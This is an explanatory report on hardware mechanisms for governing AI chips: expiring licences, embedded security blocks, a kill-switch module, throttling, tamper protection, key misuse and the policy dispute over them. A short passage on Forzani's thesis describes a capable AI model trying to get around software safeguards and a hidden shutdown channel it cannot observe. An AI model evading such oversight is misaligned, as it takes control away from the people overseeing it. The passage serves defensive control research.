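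Licences can be renewed at an air-gapped site too. A licence is a short file, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that someone can deliver it on a physical drive. Customers already carry licence files into such sites for some of Nvidia's software. They can avoid those licences by not using the software, but a licence check in the chip's own firmware or circuits would be harder to avoid.

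### How a renewal works

The chip first generates a nonce, a fresh random number like the one a verifier supplies in attestation. The nonce comes from the chip here because the chip has to check that the authority's answer is new.

The customer's staff send the nonce to the authority over a network, or copy it onto a drive and carry the drive off site. If the authority decides that the chip may keep running, it uses its secret key to sign a message containing the nonce and an allowance. This signed message is the licence, and the staff bring it back to the chip.

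The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the designer put in the chip or its firmware. It also checks that the nonce is the one it generated, so the customer can't use an old licence or one meant for another chip. If both checks succeed, the chip adds the allowance to a counter, which falls as the chip works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

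A customer could get around a calendar expiry date by setting back the clock on the host computer, which is where a chip normally gets the date. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) instead proposes limiting the number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can count them, and they correspond closely to hours of use. The paper's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

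*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations, so that training runs above a certain size need further approval. Suppose 10,000 chips each get an allowance of 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Together they can perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold, before they all need new licences. Using up the allowance takes about 29 days at the speed and 40% usage assumed earlier. A customer could still spread a larger run over several renewals, so the authority would have to find out what the chips are doing before renewing the licences.

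*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewals conditional on reports of a chip's activity or location. If an inspector finds that 200 of a customer's 10,000 chips are missing, the licensing authority can refuse to renew the licences for those 200.

The licence issuer has to know which chip each request comes from, and a random number (a nonce) alone doesn't identify a chip. A customer could submit nonces from a diverted chip while the chip it claims to be renewing sits unplugged in a storeroom. The chip therefore has to sign its nonce with its attestation key, or the licence has to name the chip.

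### Three designs compared

Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in firmware, so it could run on some chips that customers already own. The 2025 design builds thousands of copies of the check into the circuits of future chips. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, describes a hardware module that acts when it receives an authenticated command, so it doesn't stop a chip by default.

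| | Petrie's firmware licence | Petrie's embedded off-switch | Forzani's module |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops the chip | The licence runs out | The licence runs out | A command arrives |
| Change to the chip | New firmware | Thousands of small circuits throughout the chip | One module that monitors writes to memory |
| What exists | A written design | A written design | A circuit description, tested with two GPU designs |
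| Chip area | No addition | About 0.5% for 10,000 circuits | Less than one part per million |
| Lead time | 3 to 6 months to develop, about a year to deploy | Years, with no exact estimate | No estimate |
| Chips already sold | Those with suitable security features, if the owner installs the firmware | None | None |

None of the three includes a cost estimate in dollars. The extra chip area would cost little, so most of the expense would probably be in design, testing and running the service that issues the licences.

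### A firmware update for existing chips

When a chip with Petrie's firmware starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence that names that chip, allows a plausible number of cycles and has the regulator's signature. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing. The main version uses licence numbers rather than nonces. Each licence's number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. The chip records the number before it starts work, so the customer can't use the same licence twice.

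This method suits an air-gapped site because most of the data flows inwards. The customer sends the regulator a list of its chips' identities, by email if necessary, and after that mainly has to bring in licences. Each chip can also store several licences for later use. Petrie keeps the nonce method as a fallback for chips that have no secure place to record which licences they have used.

The firmware relies on three security features. The chip must check that its manufacturer signed the firmware, refuse older versions that lack the licence check, and have permanent memory that the owner can't easily alter. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes the first two. Petrie infers the third, because the chip has to store the number of the oldest firmware version it may accept.

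It isn't clear how much of that memory is free. One option is to use the chip's spare fuses, each of which can be burned only once. Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of these unused bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 free bits would last less than two years with weekly licences and almost 25 years with 90-day licences. Restarts would use them up faster, because a chip that powers down loses the rest of its allowance and has to start a new licence. A regulator might therefore have to choose longer licences than it wanted, or use nonces.

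Petrie estimated in 2024 that a developer would need three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Petrie compared the task with Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise a particular kind of work. A licence check is probably simpler because it applies to all work. But Petrie didn't have access to internal details of AI chips, so these estimates are rough. More than two years later, no chipmaker appears to have released licensing firmware for its data-centre chips.

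### Which chips already sold could be covered

Petrie names only the H100 as apparently suitable. Newer Nvidia chips probably have the same three features, but Nvidia would have to confirm this and write the firmware. Too little is public about Google's TPUs to tell whether they could be covered. A chip that lacks one of the features could perhaps run a licence check, but its owner could bypass the check fairly easily.

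Even a suitable chip is covered only after its owner installs the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require this by law. Otherwise, a supplier could make the update a condition of the warranty, or the US Commerce Department could make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives might persuade a large cloud company but not a smuggler, so most chips already smuggled would not be covered.

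The update would still be useful for chips that are stolen or diverted later. If someone stole 500 updated H100s from an honest customer, the chips would reject the older firmware and stop working when their licences expired.

The regulator also needs proof that the owner has installed the update and blocked the older versions. Petrie proposes getting this proof through attestation, perhaps with an extra field showing the oldest version the chip accepts. Nvidia's monitoring service doesn't attest H100s, so Nvidia would have to add that function or give inspectors another way to check.

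### Thousands of security blocks

A single licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target, so the 2025 design builds thousands of independent circuits, called security blocks, into the chip. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and keeps its own counter. It also does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data within the chip. When its counter reaches zero, the block stops doing that job and the chip's calculations go wrong. To keep using the chip without a valid licence, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

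Petrie calculates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But chip designers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout, and a flaw in the blocks could stop chips that have valid licences.

Every block needs its own licence. To calculate how likely a new nonce is to match an old one, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authority would then sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, which a small group of servers could probably manage. Even after five years at that rate, a new 128-bit nonce would have about one chance in 10<sup>25</sup> of matching one the authority had already approved.

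Air-gapped sites are a bigger problem. The nonces take up roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, so a site with 10,000 chips would have to send out about 100 megabytes at each renewal. That fits easily on a drive, but random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a defence ministry's security staff couldn't tell from the file whether someone had hidden secrets in it. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centres.

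The counters also start at zero whenever the chip powers on. After a power cut, all 10,000 chips would stay idle until staff had carried new nonces out and new licences in. The customer couldn't keep spare licences, because a licence works only with a nonce that the block has just generated. The firmware design avoids this delay if the chip has unused licences in its memory.

Petrie gives no date for the embedded off-switch, but notes that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing what customers already have takes longer. The 2024 paper estimated that building a licence check into hardware would take two to four years, and Ansari cites four years for new chips to become common. Adding these together, most AI chips in use would probably lack the blocks until the 2030s, even if a designer had started at the end of 2026.

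### The Princeton module

Forzani's module receives a 64-byte encrypted message from a trusted monitor outside the chip. It checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject copies of earlier messages. If the message is valid, the module disables the chip or slows it down. The module also watches the data the chip writes to memory, at a point that the operating system and the AI model can't observe, and it has no software interface that they could use to bypass it.

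Forzani tested a detailed circuit description of the module with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, both much simpler than a data-centre chip. The module accepted valid messages, rejected repeated ones and switched as intended. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a millionth of a second at an H100's clock speed. Of the three designs, this one has been tested most completely, though nobody has manufactured a chip with the module.

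The tests don't cover an owner who blocks the command. The thesis is mainly about a capable AI model that tries to get around software safeguards, and in that case the data centre's owner may well want the command to get through. But a customer that wants to keep its chips running can block the command, and it never reaches an air-gapped site.

Forzani also tried to hide the message in ordinary sentences. Forzani encoded it in the numbers that a language model uses to represent the sentences' meaning, and recovering it takes a full run of a model. This could make a command harder to filter out. But a suspicious customer could look for the sentences, which were statistically unusual enough to detect, and for the decoding program, which behaved differently from normal use of a model.

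For a connected site, a designer could combine expiring licences with a shutdown command, which would stop the chips almost at once if it got through. If the customer blocked the command, the chips would still stop when their licences expired.

### Slowing a chip down

A chip can slow down instead of stopping completely when its licence expires. This lets a hospital retrieve its files or finish an urgent job while it sorts out a failed renewal, but it also lets a customer that has lost its licence do some forbidden work.

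In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) tested ways to slow a chip by restricting its memory. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running parts of several language models. Shrinking the L2 cache, a type of on-chip memory, to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a user's prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing instead. A supervisor would need both restrictions to slow both stages.

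The restrictions would need at most about 10,000 small storage circuits, a negligible number for a chip of that size. They took full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The simulations covered only the use of trained models, so the effect on training is unknown.

An 80% slowdown would also leave a large site with a lot of computing power. Ten thousand chips at 20% of their normal speed do as much work as 2,000 at full speed, enough to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 145 days. Ansari reports that the research organisation RAND has described a stricter version of offline licensing, in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. The same 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100 and take about eight years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

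### How ready the technology is

RAND's researchers compared their scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra processor functions for customers with a licence. Intel On Demand shows that a company can sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence, but not that such a licence would stop an owner determined to bypass it.

Ansari rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari rates licensing built on the security features of today's commercial chips as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. That rating doesn't cover protection against a foreign state with physical access to the chips. An interdisciplinary workshop on hardware controls for AI left several questions about implementation open and called for more research into designs that are robust and work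 at scale.

Forzani submitted the thesis a few days after Ansari's paper appeared. The tests in the thesis are a step towards a prototype, but they concern a module that waits for commands, so they don't show that thousands of licence checks would work together on a large chip.

Ansari considers the politics harder than the engineering and calls remote disablement politically "speculative", because many governments would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority can shut down. Chip designers also have little reason to add the function unless they gain something in return or a law requires it, as Representative Foster's announced bill might. Petrie suggests that governments could let designers sell licensed chips to customers that export rules now exclude.

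### How long a licence should last

After the authority refuses to renew, the chips keep running until their current licences expire. Suppose a customer has *N* chips whose licences each last *D* days, with the renewals spread evenly over that period. Some chips have just renewed and have *D* days left, while others are about to run out. The average is *D*/2, so the computing that remains is:

*N* × *D*/2 chip-days

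For 10,000 chips, 7-day licences leave 35,000 chip-days and 90-day licences leave 450,000. At the speed and usage assumed earlier, a chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, which gives the following totals:

| Length of licence | Computing left after refusal | Operations left | Renewals per year | Chips stopped by a three-day failure to renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5,000 chip-days | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3,650,000 | All |
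| 7 days | 35,000 chip-days | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 521,000 | About 4,300 |
| 30 days | 150,000 chip-days | 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 122,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 days | 450,000 chip-days | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 41,000 | About 330 |

With 90-day licences, the customer could in theory start a training run on the day of the refusal and still pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Licences for a site of this size would have to last less than about 58 days to keep the remaining computing below that threshold, and a larger site would need shorter ones. With 90-day licences, half of the chips would still be running 45 days after the refusal, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "pause button".

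These totals are upper limits for a single training run, because the customer would lose chips throughout the run. About 1,430 chips would stop each day with 7-day licences, and 111 with 90-day licences. The customer would have to keep redistributing the work among the remaining chips.

If all the chips renewed on the same day, the computing a customer could still do would depend on how long the licences had left when the authority decided to stop renewing them. With 90-day licences, it could be anything from almost nothing to 900,000 chip-days. A customer planning a forbidden run would start it just after a renewal. Staggering the renewals removes that advantage.

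Short licences are riskier for honest customers. The last column of the table assumes that chips renew only when their licences run out and that the authority can't issue new ones for three days, perhaps because its server has failed. With 7-day licences, 43% of the site would stop. Shorter licences also need more renewals, so more of them can fail. If one renewal in 10,000 went wrong, a site with 7-day licences would lose a chip about once a week, and a site with 90-day licences would lose one about four times a year. A single stopped chip can interrupt a training job that uses thousands of chips.

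Renewing early reduces this risk. If chips renew their 7-day licences two days before they expire, a failure of up to two days stops none of them. But each chip then has between two and nine days left, and the computing the chips can still do after a refusal rises from 35,000 to 55,000 chip-days. Giving every chip one spare 7-day licence instead would raise it to 105,000. Petrie notes that owners might stockpile licences to keep computing after a refusal, and suggests that the regulator ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

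Someone has to carry each batch of licences into an air-gapped site. Seven-day licences would require a courier every week if all the chips renewed together, or every day if renewals were evenly staggered. Ninety-day licences renewed together would require only four visits a year, and an inspector could bring them after checking a sample of the chips. Many air-gapped customers would probably insist on 90-day licences, and the authority would have to accept that, if it refused to renew them, the last chip might keep running for three months.

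## Tampering by the owner and misuse by the key holder

An expiring licence works only if the chip's owner can't remove or bypass the part that checks it. The owner has years to try in private and can afford to ruin a few chips. But a control that the owner can't remove gives power to whoever holds the keys. A company or government office that holds them, or a thief who steals them, might use them to spy on lawful users or shut down their chips.

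### Tamper-evident and tamper-responding protection

Tamper-evident protection leaves a mark when someone opens or alters the hardware, as a numbered seal on a server case does. It helps only if an inspector notices the mark and the supplier can act on it. If an inspector visits once a year, the owner could use an altered chip for most of that year before anyone found out.

Tamper-responding protection detects an attack and responds automatically, often by erasing a secret key. It doesn't depend on anyone visiting the site, so it suits air-gapped sites better. For the embedded off-switch, Petrie suggests circuits that reset the chip's usage allowance when they detect electrical interference.

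A chip's response to tampering has to leave the owner worse off. A chip that has lost its attestation key can no longer prove its identity, but it may compute as fast as before. If the chip also needs that key to request new licences, it stops working when its current licence runs out.

False alarms are the main drawback. If one chip in 1,000 erased its key by mistake each year, a site with 10,000 chips would lose ten, far fewer than to ordinary failures at the 5% rate assumed earlier. But a power surge that triggered every sensor in the building could disable the whole site.

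Researchers with physical access to servers have broken the attestation protections of commercial processors. Intel and AMD responded that these protections are not designed to stop such attacks. That is a reasonable answer for a cloud operator that guards its own building, but at a customer site the person with physical access is the one under supervision. Google's TPU 8tx relies on AMD's technology to check its accelerators, so a supplier should be cautious about trusting that check in a customer's building.

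### What one extracted key is worth

If every chip has its own secret key, an owner who extracts one can impersonate only that chip, and the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate once it learns of the theft. If 100,000 chips share a key, an owner who extracts it can impersonate all of them, and the manufacturer can't revoke the key without also rejecting the chips of every honest customer.

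Suppose extracting a key from the first chip costs $2 million in equipment and staff, and each later extraction costs $20,000. Extracting separate keys from 10,000 chips would cost about $202 million, or $20,200 per chip. If all the chips shared one key, the owner would pay only the first $2 million, or $200 per chip.

Petrie's main design avoids the problem by storing no secret on the chip, only the authority's public key. A design flaw common to all the blocks could still work like a shared key, so Petrie would mix several block designs in each chip, including some that quantum computers couldn't defeat and one that uses no cryptography. To find secret changes made in the factory, auditors would take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips.

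The authority's signing key is worth far more to a thief than any key on a chip, because it can produce unlimited licences. Petrie proposes using different signing keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided into 100 equal batches, a thief with one stolen key could license 10,000 chips instead of a million. The design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits, so the authority couldn't replace that key after a theft unless the designer had included a spare.

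### Smugglers and states

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He blamed "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion in total, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each.

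At those prices, an extra $20,200 per chip would be roughly half the chip's value, and many smugglers would probably look for chips without the protection. An extra $200 would hardly matter to them. Protection against smugglers therefore doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it costs the owner a large amount for each chip.

The main opponent in Petrie's analysis is stronger than an ordinary smuggler. It is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and expert staff, and it wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If it spent the whole sum on 10,000 chips, it would pay $100,000 for each, which is more than they are worth, but with 100,000 chips it would pay only $10,000 for each. Tamper protection therefore works better when inspections limit how many chips can go missing.

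A government that can't buy the chips legally may be willing to pay several times their market price. It may also have agents at the chip's designer or factory, or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. It can work openly, so a broken seal doesn't deter it. Petrie treats protection against such a state as a more ambitious goal. A supplier that sells to a foreign defence ministry should probably expect tamper protection to delay the ministry's engineers but not stop them permanently.

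### China's questions about the H20

Chinese officials worried about misuse by the key holder. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit documents, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a system.

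The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). It noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

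The regulator was right about the plans in Washington. Representative Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Five days after the summons, a senior US official confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to improve chip tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

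Those were only plans and don't show that the H20 had either function. But a buyer can't easily check what a chip contains, so the plans gave the regulator grounds to question a product already on sale. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been the regulator's only motive.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's objections to kill switches in August 2025. Reber argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, because a hacker who gained control of it could disable every chip that has one. Security engineers normally add several layers of protection so that no one flaw can bring down a system. In Reber's view, a kill switch would deliberately add a flaw like Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors that companies and governments hurried to fix when researchers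 found them.

Reber also lists places where a stopped chip could hurt people, including CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar. This is a weaker argument against the Chip Security Act, because Huizenga's text exempts products not designed or marketed for AI data centres. The argument still applies to a hospital that analyses its scans on data-centre chips.

Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Supporters of kill switches sometimes compare them to the function that lets people find or erase a lost phone, but Reber rejects this because the phone's owner controls that function and can choose not to use it. The car comparison suits a chip with a secret switch, or one bought without conditions. It is less convincing for a leased chip whose contract states when the supplier may stop it.

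Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted calls and data, but the government kept keys that could decrypt them. Reber argues that this created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit and made users distrust the system.

In 1994, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users of the chip could keep its encryption while locking the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, describes this as a major flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, but it is better evidence that owners can defeat a built-in control than that thieves can misuse one. The group also reports that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Those poor sales support Nvidia's point about trust more directly than the flaw does.

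### Criticism of the Chip Security Act

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises similar objections to the Chip Security Act. American and allied governments, armies and hospitals use the same chips as foreign customers. An attacker who found a flaw in the security mechanism might learn where these institutions' most sensitive computers are, or even disable them. Older chips could still have such flaws after the rules had changed.

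The group was criticising an early version. Huizenga's later text doesn't direct officials to require kill switches, so the warning about disabled chips now applies mainly to other proposals, such as offline licensing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls offline licensing a potential backdoor that attackers could use to make all US-made chips useless.

### Separating location checks from the power to disable

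The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that ping software can neither stop a chip nor read what it is computing. For location checks, this is a good answer to the kill-switch objection.

Location checks could expose where chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a ping places a chip only within about 50 miles, so a thief who stole the results might learn which city a military computer was in but not which building. The group adds that companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Huizenga's text is less reassuring because it lets the Commerce Department demand each chip's location and user for its own records.

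Usage reports don't require the ability to disable chips either, since Nvidia's monitoring agent only reads data. But they reveal much more than a ping does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund itself points out that power readings could show when a company trains its models. The risk of spying is therefore a more serious objection to usage reports than the risk of shutdown.

For expiring licences, the reply is no help at all, because their purpose is to stop the chip.

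### Publishing the code

Because Nvidia's agent is open source, customers can check that it doesn't copy their files or models. But the code doesn't show what happens to the data the agent sends once it reaches Nvidia's cloud service. A designer could also make its location software open source.

Reber defends monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent. But overseas cloud companies now have to use Nvidia's service, so their consent is less free. Because the code is open, these companies can see what they have to report, but they cannot refuse to report it.

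With licence firmware, the customer also has to know that the chip runs the published code, not another version signed by the designer. If the designer made it possible, the customer could compile the published code and compare its hash with the one in the chip's signed statement. Independent researchers could then look for hidden commands. The code would also show that the authority can stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence, but publishing it would not remove that power.

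### Signing by several parties

A thief who steals a kill-switch key can use it to stop lawful users' chips. If chips rely on expiring licences instead, a thief who copies the licence key can keep smuggled chips running but can't stop lawful users' chips. To stop those, an attacker has to destroy the key or prevent the authority from using it. Petrie warns that the chips would stop for good if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, and suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places.

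The authority can also divide the signing power among several organisations. Suppose *n* of them hold keys and a licence needs signatures from any *k*. A thief then has to steal *k* keys to issue licences. Renewals stop if *n* − *k* + 1 of the organisations refuse to sign or can't. With five organisations, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal to issue licences | Organisations that must refuse or fail to stop renewals |
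|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but wrongful shutdown easier. Requiring three of five balances the two.

The organisations also have to be independent of one another. The US government split the Clipper chip's keys between two of its own agencies, which did little to reassure people who distrusted the government. A Chinese customer would have the same doubts about five American companies, because the US government could legally order all five to refuse. Petrie mentions countries that belong to an international agreement as possible authorities. A customer might accept a group that included its own government or a neutral one.

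Location checks do not authorise a chip to run, so they have less need for several signers. A supervisor could use trusted servers from different operators so that a false time from one server is less likely to decide the result. The agent could encrypt usage reports so that several organisations had to agree before anyone could read them. This would prevent a single employee from spying on a customer, but not a group that agreed to do so.

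### Ten days without a licence authority

Suppose a hospital analyses scans on 100 chips with seven-day licences, and the licence authority goes offline for ten days. The chips run day and night and renew only when their licences expire, with the renewals spread evenly over the week. About 14 chips stop each day until all 100 have stopped at the end of the seventh day. The hospital loses 650 of its normal 1,000 chip-days.

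With Petrie's embedded design, a brief power cut on the second day would make this worse by stopping all 100 chips at once.

A grace period lets a chip run for a fixed time after its licence expires. With ten days' grace, the hospital loses nothing as long as the chips don't restart. But a chip can't distinguish an outage from a refusal, because in both cases it receives no valid licence. The authority can't solve this by sending a signed refusal, since a dishonest owner would block the message. Customers that have rightly lost their licences therefore get the grace period too. A customer with 10,000 chips would have 135,000 chip-days left after a refusal instead of 35,000. At the speed and usage assumed earlier, 135,000 chip-days are enough for 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, almost half of the EU's threshold.

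A backup signer can issue licences when the authority can't. If it takes two days to start work, 29 of the hospital's chips stop in the meantime, and the hospital loses about 29 chip-days. Two days' grace covers that gap:

| Arrangement | Chip-days the hospital loses, out of 1,000 | Extra running time after a justified refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day licences alone | 650 | None |
| Renewal two days early | 450 | 2 days |
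| Three days' grace | 350 | 3 days |
| Ten days' grace | 0 | 10 days |
| Backup signer after two days | About 29 | None |
| Backup signer after two days, with two days' grace | 0 | 2 days |

The backup needs an up-to-date list of the chips whose licences the authority has refused to renew. Otherwise, a customer who has been refused could wait for an outage and apply to the backup. A backup that can sign licences on its own also gives thieves a second key to steal. Requiring signatures from three of five organisations avoids this, and the hospital could still renew its licences if one or two of them went offline for ten days.

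Backup signers don't help if the fault is in the network that carries the requests. For that case, Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. The hospital also needs other computers for urgent scans, since it could lose its chips to a fire or flood as well.

### Permitted grounds and appeals

Grace periods and backup signers don't protect a customer when the authority chooses to refuse renewal, whether for a mistaken reason or a political one. The parties can agree in advance on when the authority may refuse and how the customer can appeal. For example, they could allow refusal when inspectors find chips missing but not when an invoice is late. Petrie leaves these decisions out of the off-switch design.

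If a chip wrongly fails a location check, the customer may face an inspection or a delayed order, which an appeal can usually put right afterwards. But if someone reads a secret in a usage report, an appeal can't make it secret again. The agreement should therefore limit who may read the reports, for what purpose, and how long the supplier may keep them.

If the authority wrongly refuses a licence, the hospital needs a decision on its appeal before its chips stop. The authority could issue temporary licences during the appeal, but these would also let a customer whose appeal has no merit keep its chips running. In 30 days, the hospital's 100 chips could perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 1% of the EU's threshold. A site with 10,000 chips could pass the threshold in the same time.

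An agreement could therefore let small sites run until the reviewer decides, but allow large sites to run for only a few days. The limit would have to apply to the total number of chips under common ownership, or a large customer could avoid it by dividing its chips among shell companies.
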